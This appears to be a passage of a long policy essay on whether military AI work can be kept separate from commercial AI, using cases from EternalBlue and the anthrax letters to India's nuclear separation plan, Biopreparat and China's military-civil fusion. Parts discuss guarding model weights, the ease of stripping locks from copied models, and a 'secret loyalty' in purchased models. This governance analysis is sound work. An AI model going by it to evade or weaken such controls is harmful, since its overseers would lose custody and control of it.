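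Officials briefed a few companies in August on the framework for these reviews and said the administration would not publish it. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, calling it a "de facto licensing regime". Companies outside the briefing may be reluctant to join a scheme they know little about. The framework reportedly covers only closed models, so it puts most of this pressure on developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

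These criticisms concern what officials could do and are not evidence that they have used the reviews to punish anyone. Anthropic's experience is more suggestive. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in April the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model even though the Pentagon had blacklisted the company. That same month, Dario Amodei met the White House chief of staff and the treasury secretary to discuss government use of Mythos and the company's security practices. Both sides called the meeting productive, but a company could plausibly make concessions on one subject to get agreement on the other.

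#### A weaker civilian alternative

A civilian office could help companies with security while giving the military less leverage. The obvious candidate is CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. But in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026), Jessica Ji of Georgetown University says the centre lacks the staff and computing of the companies it tests. CAISI might therefore struggle to replace the NSA.

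CAISI's independence is also in doubt. In June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter about reports that CAISI had received orders to stop publishing its findings. By November, staff at the centre, by then called CAISSI, were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A civilian agency gives companies little protection from political pressure if the president's staff can direct it informally and the public can't read its results.

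Congress could make the arrangement safer by writing the conditions for security help into law. A company that met published standards might be entitled to help, with a right to appeal to a court whose judges had security clearances. Officials would have to keep decisions about security help separate from negotiations over military contracts. These rules would not remove the state's leverage, but they would let a company challenge an official who used it to demand something unrelated.

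### EternalBlue and WannaCry

If the state is to guard dangerous AI, its record with other dangerous things is relevant. Known failures can show how military custody fails, but not how often it works, because failures are much more likely than successes to become public.

The NSA found a flaw in the way Windows computers share files and wrote EternalBlue, a program that used the flaw to take control of them over a network. The Washington Post reported that the agency used EternalBlue for more than five years before Microsoft learned of the flaw. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools, and in April 2017 it published EternalBlue.

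A month later, the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to spread from computer to computer, encrypting files and demanding payment to unlock them. It infected more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted about a third of the health service's hospital trusts, which cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In June, the NotPetya attack used the same tool and did about $10 billion in damage, by a White House estimate. Both governments blamed Russia's military for NotPetya.

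The public still doesn't know how the Shadow Brokers got the tools. They might have had an insider, or found the tools on a computer that the NSA had used in an operation. The security company Symantec later found that a Chinese hacking group had used a version of another NSA tool more than a year before the April leak, perhaps after observing it in an attack. If so, using a secret tool can be enough to let others copy it.

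Companies can also fail to keep hacking tools secure. In 2015 someone broke into Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spyware to governments, and published its files. Criminals were soon using exploits from them. The leak of EternalBlue, an NSA exploit, is therefore poor evidence that companies guard such tools better than intelligence agencies do.

The NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft's software secret, which left Microsoft's customers exposed for years. The people who suffered most from the later leak had nothing to do with the agency. This is evidence against counting the military as safe just because it keeps criminals out of its own buildings. A military AI that found many such flaws could create the same risk on a larger scale, even if nobody ever stole its weights.

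Unlike EternalBlue, a small program that someone could copy in seconds, a frontier model's weights are large enough for a slow connection to delay a thief. Microsoft was also able to protect computers from EternalBlue with a fix, released two months before WannaCry and reportedly after a warning from the NSA, but a developer can't send out an update that makes a stolen model harmless.

### The anthrax letters

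In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others became ill. The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland, had sent the letters alone. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial.

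Part of the evidence was genetic. When scientists grew the spores from the letters, a few colonies looked unusual because they carried mutations. The FBI developed tests for four of these mutations, then collected more than 1,000 samples of the same strain from laboratories. Eight samples had all four mutations, and investigators traced all eight to a flask called RMR-1029, which Ivins looked after.

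The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed this work in 2011. It agreed that the letters contained the Ames strain, which laboratories used in research, but concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores had come from. The genetic results were consistent with an origin in the flask, but the same mutations might have arisen separately in another culture, a possibility the FBI had not explored thoroughly enough.

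The Council also found that the spores had not come straight from the flask, so someone must have grown more of them in at least one further step. It could not say how much skill that needed, and thought that preparing the material might have taken from a few days to several months. The Council did not consider whether Ivins was guilty. The Justice Department replied that its case also rested on other evidence, such as his unusual late hours in the laboratory.

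If the FBI was right, the attacker was one of the people the Army trusted to protect the country from anthrax. Guards and locked doors were little use against him because he was allowed in and could work alone at night. A rule requiring two people to be present might have stopped him, which is a good reason to apply a similar rule to model weights. Such a rule still wouldn't help much if one person could legitimately copy a model and later alter the copy in private, just as someone grew new spores away from the flask.

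If the FBI was wrong, the culprit may never have faced consequences, and investigators spent years on the wrong people. They had already pursued another scientist, Steven Hatfill, who later received a settlement worth $5.8 million from the government. Material from the flask had gone to another laboratory, so investigators had to consider people there too. A military institution that shares model weights needs a record of every copy and everyone who has used it, kept by someone who doesn't have access to the weights.

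## What happened when nuclear, space and biological work was divided

States have tried several times since 1945 to divide military from civilian work on dangerous technologies. None of these attempts was a controlled experiment, because we can't observe how the Cold War would have gone without them. But the laws, accounts and weapons they left behind show where each boundary ran, what kept crossing it and whose misuse it made harder.

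### A civilian commission that built bombs

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project, which made the first atomic bombs, and after the war Congress debated whether the Army should stay in charge. Senator Brien McMahon, with help from atomic scientists, proposed a civilian commission with no military role. General Leslie Groves, who had led the project, persuaded another senator to add a military board, according to the Nuclear Museum. Groves also objected to civilians holding the weapons, as Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts, but he lost that argument.

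The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put five civilians in charge of the Atomic Energy Commission and barred them from having any other job or business. The commission would own all fissionable material in the country, the existing bombs, and every plant that could make enough material for a bomb. It could give material to hospitals and researchers, but never enough for a weapon.

The same law made the commission responsible for building the country's nuclear weapons. It could do military research and produce weapons as long as the president consented at least once a year. The director of its Division of Military Application had to be a member of the armed forces. The commission had to tell a Military Liaison Committee about everything with a military use, and the committee could take a dispute to the secretaries of war and the navy, and through them to the president.

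Civilian control differs from separation, because civilians can be in charge while military and civilian work share people, plants and money. The United States had civilian control without separation. An AI equivalent would be a civilian agency that trained a public chatbot and a targeting model in the same building.

Civilian control did make one kind of misuse harder, namely a commander using a bomb on his own authority. When the armed forces asked President Truman for custody of the weapons in July 1948, he refused, reportedly saying he did not want a "dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one. But in 1951, during the Korean War, he gave the Air Force nine bomb cores, and from the Eisenhower administration onward the military obtained custody of nearly every weapon, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

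Geography had much to do with the move from civilian to military custody of nuclear weapons. The President and the Bomb, describing the Pentagon's own history of custody, notes that the United States relied heavily on overseas bases in the 1950s. Bomber crews there could not wait for a civilian official to bring a weapon's nuclear core.

The military still needed the president's authority, given directly or delegated in advance, before it could use a weapon. From 1962 the government also began fitting some weapons with coded locks, so that whoever held one could not set it off without the code. These controls on use outlasted civilian custody and did more to prevent unauthorized use. They did not protect against misuse by the president, who approved the production of bombs, settled disputes between the commission and the military, and could order an attack.

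The Atomic Energy Commission caused harm even though it was a civilian body. It tested nuclear bombs in Nevada from 1951 and assured people who lived downwind that they were safe. Its military mission gave it many of the same reasons for secrecy as the Army. In 1990 Congress apologised to those living downwind and set up a compensation fund.

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* opened nuclear power to private companies but kept the Atomic Energy Commission and the Military Liaison Committee. By the early 1970s critics were more worried about another conflict of interest, which was that the commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress abolished the commission in 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the licensing of civilian reactors, and a separate agency took over weapons and energy research. Three years later, Congress moved the weapons work and most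 federal energy programmes into a single department, as Anders, Holl and colleagues (1983) describe in *The United States Nuclear Weapon Program*.

The 1974 reorganisation separated the regulator from the developer but left civilian and military research together. Power companies got a regulator that could refuse them a licence, but the weapons plants did not.

### Weapons material from a power station

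Commercial power stations had little direct part in American weapons production until the government needed tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that increases a warhead's explosive power. Half of any stock of tritium decays in about 12.3 years, so it has to be replaced regularly. The last American reactor making tritium for weapons shut down in 1988.

Since 2003 Watts Bar, a power station in Tennessee, has made tritium for the Energy Department for use in nuclear weapons. Workers put rods containing lithium into the reactor core. While the reactor generates electricity for sale, neutrons from the uranium fuel turn some of the lithium into tritium. At the next refuelling, workers take the rods out and send them to a government plant in South Carolina, which extracts the gas.

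Since the early 1980s, American law has barred anyone from using "special nuclear material" made in licensed commercial reactors for nuclear explosives. The term covers plutonium and enriched uranium but not tritium. Officials who reviewed the plan in 1998 found no legal obstacle and pointed out that the station's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, is a federal corporation.

The arrangement still needs some separation in the fuel supply. Foreign suppliers sell uranium and enrichment services on condition that the buyer uses them peacefully, so a reactor making tritium needs fuel free of that condition. The last large American plant that could produce unrestricted enriched uranium closed in 2013, and the Energy Department has since drawn on government stockpiles.

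Using Watts Bar saved the cost of a dedicated tritium plant, and there is no sign that it helped anyone steal or misuse a weapon. But the United States asks other countries to keep power stations out of weapons programmes, and it now has a weaker claim to follow that rule itself.

The legal definition has the clearest parallel in AI. A law that barred the armed forces from using commercial frontier models might not cover the companies' training data, smaller models or test results, any of which could matter as much to a military laboratory as the frontier models.

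### India's separation plan

India's case is closer to a test of separation, because its government agreed to separate civilian and military work in a programme that had developed without such a division. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, reportedly with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Foreign nuclear assistance then dwindled. In July 2005 Prime Minister Manmohan Singh and President George W. Bush agreed to restore it. India would separate its civilian facilities from its military ones and let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nuclear material at the civilian sites stayed in peaceful use.

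*Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2006) states that India would place 14 of its 22 power reactors, operating or under construction, under inspection by 2014. The inspected share of its generating capacity would rise from 19% to 65%. *Bush, Singh Advance Nuclear Deal* (Arms Control Association) points out that six of the 14 were already under inspection or due to be, so the plan added eight.

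Another eight reactors stayed outside, as did India's fast breeder reactors, which can make more plutonium than they consume, and most of the plants that extract plutonium from used fuel. India alone would decide whether future reactors counted as civilian. India also left out facilities that did no military work but stood on sites where military work was done. The Congressional Research Service wrote that this suggested the plan "did not really seek to separate facilities".

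#### How imported fuel could free uranium for bombs

Critics argued that the plan could help India build bombs even if India obeyed every rule, because uranium is fungible (one tonne can replace another).

Suppose a country mines *D* tonnes of uranium a year. Its inspected reactors need *I* tonnes and its uninspected power reactors need *U*. If it can't import any, the most it can spare for weapons is:

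*D* − *I* − *U*

If other countries start selling it fuel for the inspected reactors, the most it can spare becomes:

*D* − *U*

The weapons programme can gain *I* tonnes a year even if none of the imported uranium is used in weapons. Inspectors could check every imported fuel rod and truthfully report no diversion. In *Fissile Materials in South Asia*, Mian, Nayyar and colleagues (2006) assessed how much extra weapons plutonium such imports would make possible.

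Estimates from 2006 suggested that the heavy-water reactors on India's civilian list would need about 300 tonnes of natural uranium a year, and that everything outside inspection, including the existing weapons programme, would need roughly 375 tonnes. India was mining less than 300 tonnes, though new mines might raise this to between 450 and 500. Even then, it would fall 175 to 225 tonnes short each year without imports. It would have 75 to 125 tonnes to spare only with both the higher output from new mines and imports for the inspected reactors under the agreement.

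India could have used spare uranium to make plutonium for bombs by changing the fuel in a power reactor more often. Fuel usually stays in the core long enough to make the plutonium somewhat less suitable for weapons. Changing it about seven times as often produces weapons-grade plutonium, but raises a typical Indian reactor's uranium use from 32 tonnes a year to about 222. Running one reactor this way part of the time might have given India 60 to 100 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year, enough for 12 to 20 simple bombs at 5 kilograms each. Its two dedicated military reactors were making about 32 kilograms a year.

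K. Subrahmanyam, an Indian strategist who had headed a board that advised the government on national security, wanted India to enlarge its nuclear arsenal quickly. The Congressional Research Service quotes his view that it was "to India's advantage to categorize as many power reactors as possible as civilian ones", because imported fuel would save domestic uranium for weapons. If he was right, putting more reactors on the civilian list would have left more uranium for the military.

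#### The governments' replies

India's government never claimed that the plan would limit its arsenal. The published plan records that both governments had agreed not to constrain the military programme and wanted civilian cooperation for energy and environmental reasons. India also argued that it was a special case because its weapons programme had grown out of research on nuclear power, which made it hard to find facilities with no military significance. It called the choice of which facilities to list "solely an Indian determination".

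American officials called the plan credible because it covered nearly two-thirds of India's current and planned thermal power reactors, included some fuel plants and storage sites, and made inspections permanent. Nicholas Burns, the State Department official who negotiated it, conceded that it was "not a perfect deal". He said it would not affect India's weapons programme and expected most new reactors to be civilian.

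Ashley Tellis gave the most detailed answer to the fungibility objection in *Atoms for War* (Carnegie Endowment, 2006). He calculated that India's two military reactors would need only about 940 to 1,090 tonnes of uranium over their lifetimes. Even if India also used a quarter of the core in each of its eight uninspected heavy-water reactors to make weapons plutonium, the ten reactors together would need no more than about 21,000 to 30,000 tonnes. They would produce enough plutonium for more than 2,000 weapons. The Congressional Research Service put India's reserves at 50,000 to 60,000 tonnes, so India did not need foreign uranium to build a very large arsenal.

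This is about how much uranium India had in the ground, but the critics' calculations were about how much it could mine each year. Tellis accepted that there was a shortage but blamed it on the government's failure to invest in mines and mills. He expected India to correct that failure within several years, with or without the agreement.

Tellis also argued that the critics' objection would rule out too much. Oil or cleaner coal technology would also reduce India's need for domestic uranium, yet nobody thought that selling India oil helped it make bombs. The United States had promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to assist other countries' weapons programmes "in any way", so by the critics' logic it could hardly trade with India at all. Tellis thought the treaty allowed fuel sales to any inspected reactor.

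He may well have been right about the law, but the comparison with oil is weaker as an argument about risk. Imported uranium replaces domestic uranium tonne for tonne, while oil replaces it only if India would otherwise have built more reactors.

#### What happened to the arsenal

In 2008 the countries that control most nuclear exports gave India a one-time exception to their rules, as the Belfer Center recounts, and India began receiving nuclear fuel. By 2022 India had imported about 7,500 tonnes of uranium from Kazakhstan and Canada in three years, according to Engineering News' *India continues with major nuclear energy development programme* (2022).

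India's arsenal has grown more slowly than critics feared. Tellis quotes a critic who put it at 50 to 100 weapons in 2006 and warned that production could rise from 6–10 bombs a year to several dozen. The Federation of American Scientists now estimates that India has produced around 190 warheads, according to The Week's *How big is India's nuclear arsenal* (2026). That is an average increase of 4.5 to 7 a year since 2006. Growth may be speeding up, since a Swedish institute's estimate rose by ten between 2025 and 2026 (The Week's *India expands nuclear arsenal to 190 warheads, deploys some for first time* (2026)).

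India also seems to have made little use of the main route critics described, at least at first. The Institute for Science and International Security (2015) estimated that most of the plutonium in India's weapons came from small dedicated reactors and a smaller amount from power reactors.

Uranium from India's own mines stayed scarce. When twelve of the fourteen reactors were under inspection, the government told parliament that the reactors eligible for imported fuel normally ran at full capacity, apart from one in a long shutdown. Ten others that depended on domestic uranium generally produced less power because it was in short supply. As late as 2019, R. Rajaraman, a physicist who had studied fungibility with Mian, told Sehgal (2019) that the shortage could affect India's military reactors.

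This is good evidence against a large uranium surplus, but imports may still have affected India's weapons program. Without them, the shortage would have been much worse, and the government would have had to choose between electricity and bombs. Imports made that choice easier, and nobody outside the government knows what it would have chosen without them.

The boundary is also less clear than a list of 14 and 8 reactors suggests. In *The Three Overlapping Streams of India's Nuclear Power Programs*, Robertson and Carlson sort the facilities into inspected civilian, uninspected civilian, and military. They found that certain provisions of India's agreement with the IAEA might allow even some inspected facilities to add to the uninspected material that could be used in weapons.

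The International Panel on Fissile Materials estimates that India has about 0.7 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium and about 9.9 tonnes of lower-grade plutonium separated from the fuel of uninspected power reactors. The second figure could be wrong by more than 5 tonnes in either direction. The panel doesn't count the lower-grade plutonium as directly available for weapons, but India could use it to fuel breeder reactors that make higher-grade plutonium.

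Robert Einhorn, then at CSIS, a Washington research institute, told Congress in 2006 that the benefits for non-proliferation were "modest". That judgement has held up fairly well. Inspection made it much harder to divert plutonium secretly from the reactors it covered, but it did not limit what India could do elsewhere. India had openly insisted on keeping that freedom.

### NASA and military space

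The National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958 divided American space work by purpose. It created NASA as a civilian agency and left the Defense Department in charge of anything "peculiar to or primarily associated with" weapons, military operations or national defence. If it was unclear who should run a project, the president decided.

NASA relied on the armed forces at first. The first American in space flew on a rocket developed from the Army's Redstone missile, and John Glenn reached orbit on an Air Force Atlas, designed to carry a nuclear warhead. Both took off from the Air Force's range at Cape Canaveral. In 1960 NASA took over the Army's main rocket team, more than 4,000 people led by Wernher von Braun. By the end of the decade NASA was much more separate from the military, with its own launch centre and a Moon rocket that was useless as a missile.

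The civilian and military space programs then joined up again to save money. NASA needed the Pentagon's political support for the Space Shuttle, so it designed a cargo bay large enough for spy satellites. In return, the military planned to launch most of its satellites on the Shuttle. The Air Force became uneasy about relying on one vehicle and won approval for a backup rocket in 1985, but the rocket was not ready when the Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986. The remaining Shuttles did not fly for more than two and a half years. In April 1986 a Titan, the military's own heavy rocket, exploded, and for a time the United States had almost no way to launch its largest spy satellites.

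It is hard to name any misuse that dividing civilian from military space work prevented. The main benefit was openness. The 1958 Space Act required NASA to publicise its results as widely as practicable, and the agency could work with foreign scientists who would never have been allowed into a missile programme. But NASA's openness did little to make military space work more open. In 1961 the United States set up the National Reconnaissance Office to run its spy satellites, and it did not admit that the office existed until 1992.

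NASA's reputation as a civilian agency could also serve a military purpose. When the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, NASA announced that one of its weather research aircraft was missing. The story collapsed within days because the Soviets had captured the pilot. After that, other countries had some reason to wonder whether NASA was covering for anything else.

### A weapons programme with a civilian name

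The Soviet Union used such a cover for an entire industry. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing, making or keeping biological weapons. Soon afterwards it set up Biopreparat, which was officially part of the civilian microbiology industry. Biopreparat made vaccines and other medical products, but its institutes also turned anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons for the Ministry of Defence. An army general ran it for most of its existence. Tens of thousands of people worked there, according to Ken Alibek, its former deputy director, who moved to the United States in 1992.

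A civilian label could hide weapons work because much of it looked the same from outside as civilian research. The Biological Weapons Convention lets laboratories keep the dangerous microbes they need to develop vaccines, and a fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a bomb. The convention had no inspectors, so other governments could only ask questions. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

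Western governments learned what Biopreparat was mainly from people who had worked there. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. American and British experts visited four sites in January 1991. They saw equipment that made little sense for civilian work, but their hosts still denied everything. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the violation in 1992.

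The Soviet military secretly controlled Biopreparat, which claimed not to make weapons. This was almost the reverse of the Atomic Energy Commission, which made weapons under open civilian control. Biopreparat's nominal separation from the military made a banned programme easier to hide, because its institutes could recruit biologists and order equipment without mentioning the army, and it did not make any misuse harder. Some of the danger spread when the Soviet Union collapsed and thousands of weapons scientists were left with little or no pay. The United States and other countries funded civilian research for them, partly so that they would not sell their skills.

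A similar AI laboratory would be even easier to disguise. Biopreparat needed special fermenters, animals and weapons test sites, while a data centre might look the same from outside whether it was training a medical assistant or a model for selecting military targets.

### Which lessons apply to software

| Case | What was separated | What stayed shared | Misuse that became harder | Misuse that moved or continued | Main difference from AI |
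|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission | Civilian authority from military command | Plants, research, budget | A commander using a bomb on his own authority | Misuse by the president; harm from the commission's own tests | A bomb can be in only one place |
| Watts Bar | Plutonium and uranium from licensed reactors, by law | Reactor, operators | None obvious | Weapons material outside the legal definition | Training data and test results are easier to move than tritium |
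| India | Inspected from uninspected reactors | Uranium supply, expertise | Secret diversion from inspected reactors | Weapons production elsewhere, possibly helped by imports | Using a model doesn't use it up |
| NASA | Agencies, budgets, missions | Rockets, launch sites, staff | None obvious | Secret work went to other agencies | Two institutions can run the same model at once |
| Biopreparat | Almost nothing except the name | Orders, money, scientists | None | A banned programme moved behind a civilian front | Military training needs no visibly different equipment |

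Nuclear inspection works partly because uranium and plutonium are rare and radioactive, so they are unusually easy to track. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) explains that obtaining the material is also the hardest step in making a bomb. An inspector can add up what entered a plant, subtract what left, and compare the result with what is there. If 5 kilograms are missing, someone may be building a weapon. This accounting doesn't work for model weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place.

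Permanent inspection is less useful for AI than for nuclear reactors because an AI model can be copied. If an inspected reactor stays in civilian use, inspectors can monitor any plutonium it produces later. A civilian AI laboratory could remain open to inspectors forever, even though an employee had already given the armed forces a copy of its model. Inspectors would need access before training finished, and they would need access to the military institution too.

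The fungibility argument fails for model weights, because a military can use the same model for payroll and targeting at the same time. It works well for computing, because chips busy with payroll aren't available for other work. Suppose a military has 100 megawatts of its own computing and uses 60 for payroll, translation and logistics. If a commercial cloud takes over that work, the 60 megawatts become available for surveillance. The cloud company could truthfully say that it handled only administrative work, just as Canada could truthfully say that its uranium went only to inspected reactors. A ban on selling companies' AI for weapons would not prevent this unless it also covered administrative work, which few people would want to ban.

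The same applies to engineers and money, which a government can move to secret work when a company takes over the routine part. How much this matters depends on what is scarce. If the military already had more chips than it could use, the extra 60 megawatts would change very little. Similarly, imported fuel would have made no difference to India's weapons if its own mines had produced plenty.

Coded locks on nuclear weapons are only partly a guide to locks on AI models. A bomb's lock is useful because a soldier who tried to get round it would probably ruin the weapon. Engineers who hold a model's weights can try to remove a lock from one copy and start again with another if they break it. The comparison with a bomb is closer for a model that stays on the developer's computers.

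Software makes the backup problem worse. The loss of *Challenger* grounded the other Shuttles because they shared its design, but the Air Force could at least order a different rocket. Institutions that all used copies of one base model would have no such alternative unless someone had trained another model separately.

Biopreparat is the case that depended least on the physical properties of the technology. Other governments could photograph its buildings, but they needed the defector Vladimir Pasechnik to explain what the institutes were for. An engineer who knows that a "civilian" AI laboratory takes orders from the army may be just as hard to replace as a source, and would need a way to report it without defecting.

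## Separation when rival states combine the two

A state that separates military from commercial AI development may have rivals that combine them. China's government has tried since 2007 to join its civilian and military technology more closely, under a strategy called military-civil fusion. If this works, a state that has kept the two apart might end up with worse military AI, then drop its safeguards to catch up. Rivals also struggle to trust each other, because it is hard to know whether another country's civilian AI laboratory is really civilian.

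### What China wants from fusion

Deng Xiaoping encouraged China's state-owned defence companies to make civilian goods. Military-civil fusion, which President Hu Jintao introduced and Xi Jinping has made central to defence policy, goes much further. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) reports that Beijing wants the army to draw on civilian technology and outside companies to compete with the state-owned conglomerates that have long dominated defence work. Officials now use the term "military-civil fusion" less often in public, but their goals seem unchanged.

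In 2017 the Chinese Communist Party set up a central commission on military-civil fusion, headed by Xi Jinping. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which regulates much of the civilian technology industry, also oversees the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities that work closely with the army.

The drone maker Sichuan Tengden is close to what Beijing wants. A former deputy director of a state-owned aircraft design institute founded it, and two regional governments invested in it. It later sold the army's Rocket Force a combat drone, the TB-001. This was one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying a complete weapons system.

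The South China Morning Post's *Why red tape is a bigger challenge than US for China's military-civilian* reports that private Chinese companies had little chance of winning defence orders until 2016, when Beijing published a list of sectors open to them. They still face red tape, corruption and American sanctions.

### The procurement records

The Chinese army publishes some of its contracts. McFaul and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology collected 2,857 notices of AI-related awards from 2023 and 2024. They looked most closely at the 338 suppliers that won at least two contracts.

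| Type of supplier | Number | Known value of contracts | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Companies that report no state ownership | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

Companies that report no state ownership won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups of suppliers, but state-owned companies got about 63% of the money. Eleven of the fifteen most successful suppliers were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties. China's policy of military-civil fusion may have brought many small companies into military AI without displacing the old conglomerates. McFaul and colleagues can't tell whether the policy was responsible, since China's technology industry was growing quickly anyway.

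The data leave out every secret contract and the notices for the first four months of 2023. Ownership is uncertain too, because the classification relies on what companies say about themselves, and many almost certainly have undisclosed ties to the state. The notices that give a price add up to only $535.5 million, while the military budget is several hundred billion dollars a year. The data are evidence of who sells to the army, but not of how good its AI is.

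The speech recognition company iFlytek illustrates how fusion could make misuse easier. It helped build China's first mass system for recognising and monitoring voices, and played a key role in state surveillance in Xinjiang and Tibet. iFlytek Digital, a closely linked former subsidiary, won 20 of the army's AI contracts. A method developed for translating speech can therefore reach the police and the army with few institutional barriers in the way.

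*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 of the Chinese army's requests for proposals from the same two years. The army wanted AI to support commanders' decisions, partly to make up for perceived weaknesses among its officers. It also wanted tools to recognise people by their faces or the way they walk, recover deleted data and make deepfakes. Some of these tools would be as useful against Chinese citizens as against a foreign army.

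Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. They don't show whether anyone delivered a working system, and they are no longer online, so other researchers would struggle to check them.

### DeepSeek and other commercial models

DeepSeek is a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights. Chinese military tenders named its models a dozen times in 2025, while only one tender named Alibaba's Qwen, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek Powers China's Military Drones, Robot Dogs* (2025).

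IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes later findings by two US House committees. A notice dated 10 July specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, where staff practise on simulated networks. Its requirements included "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". In January 2026 the army sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen. The committees identified no live operation that had used DeepSeek.

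ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* quotes the same two phrases from a March 2025 notice by a unit in Anhui province. The two notices may concern the same purchase, so they shouldn't count as separate cases without more evidence.

None of these tenders proves that DeepSeek worked with the army, because anyone can download its weights, as the makers of ChatBIT did with Meta's. The evidence of direct contact concerns another developer, Zhipu. The committees reported that people associated with a military cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees had "moderate confidence" that this indicated a channel between the unit and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

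In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies, which already included Tencent (Fortune, 2026). Companies on the list can't get American defence contracts, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and electric car maker BYD as aiding* (2026). In its Federal Register notice, the Pentagon calls Alibaba a contributor to fusion because of its affiliation with MIIT. That affiliation is weak evidence of military work, since MIIT deals with so much of the technology industry.

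Chinese military researchers use American models too. Military Times' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. In one project, researchers from an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries. They ran the Chinese model inside military networks because they considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. Researchers at a university with links to the weapons industry used Claude to generate training data for a model that monitors social media, even though Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

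The Chinese government has rejected American accusations about this practice, accusing Washington of AI "hegemonism" and saying American companies do similar things. Its foreign ministry and army did not answer Reuters' questions about the papers. In a 2021 position paper for the United Nations, China urged states not to seek absolute military advantage through AI but did not propose separating military from civilian development. Its stated policy is therefore to restrain how armies use AI while still building military AI with civilian help.

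### Would a state that separates fall behind?

The competitive objection to separation is that it slows the military, causing the state to fall behind its rivals and later abandon its safeguards in a rush to catch up. Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* (2026) reported a version of this objection from critics of the Pentagon's action against Anthropic, who feared that cutting off an American developer while foreign ones advanced would widen the gap Washington wanted to avoid. Nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence, so each step needs its own evidence.

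China's experience is some evidence that separation slows a military. Probasco and colleagues write that the army looked for commercial suppliers because the defence conglomerates had struggled to develop the technology it wanted. A military laboratory that trained its own frontier models might have similar trouble, with fewer researchers, fewer users to find its mistakes and a huge computing bill.

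But a separate institution could still buy commercial models. Suppose, for illustration, that a company releases a new model every six months, and the military needs three months to move it to a classified network and adapt it. The military would have the latest model half the time and be one release behind the other half. A three-month delay is short compared with the time needed to train a rival model from scratch. The Pentagon's switch away from Claude also suggests that it can change suppliers in months.

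A military that buys commercial models is exposed to any secret loyalty in them. A state can't have both fully separate models and the speed of the commercial market, so it would probably have to choose between them for each system.

A military that adopts AI more slowly might still keep up with its rival. China's military-civil fusion faces its own obstacles, and an army's strength also depends on its weapons, data and training. A few months' delay matters little for a model that plans deliveries of spare parts, but it could matter a great deal in cyber operations, where the first side to find a flaw may be able to use it before the other fixes it. Separation could also slow the rival, because its researchers couldn't train their own models on the answers of an isolated military model.

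The claim that the state would then abandon its safeguards has a partial precedent. The United States began to relax civilian custody of its nuclear weapons during the Korean War, though coded locks later restored some of the protection. An AI boundary would be easier to abandon, because a president could quickly sign a contract with OpenAI unless the law prevented it. Being able to drop the boundary quickly makes falling behind less dangerous, but it also means the boundary might disappear in a crisis, when the temptation to misuse AI could be strongest.

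In a preliminary working paper, *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) gives a more general reason to expect safeguards to fail. In his model, each state does better by racing, whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if everyone held back. He cites the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks about limiting such weapons. This is good evidence that war speeds up the use of weapons, but not about separation, because neither side fell behind by keeping companies out of military work.

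Separation also differs from ordinary restraint in an arms race because it makes a state's own citizens safer by reducing the chance of a coup, whereas building fewer missiles mainly makes rivals safer. If *B* is the harm that separation prevents at home and *C* is the expected harm from any military disadvantage, separation is worthwhile when *B* is greater than *C*, which can be true even if no other state follows. The race that Dasdan describes arises only if *C* is larger, or if the people in power don't care about *B*. A president who wanted to use AI against his critics would also have a reason to overstate *C* by exaggerating the foreign threat.

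Combining military and commercial development doesn't guarantee that safeguards stay in place, either. The Pentagon was already buying from commercial developers when it demanded that Anthropic drop its limits.

### Vaynman and Volpe on dual-use technology

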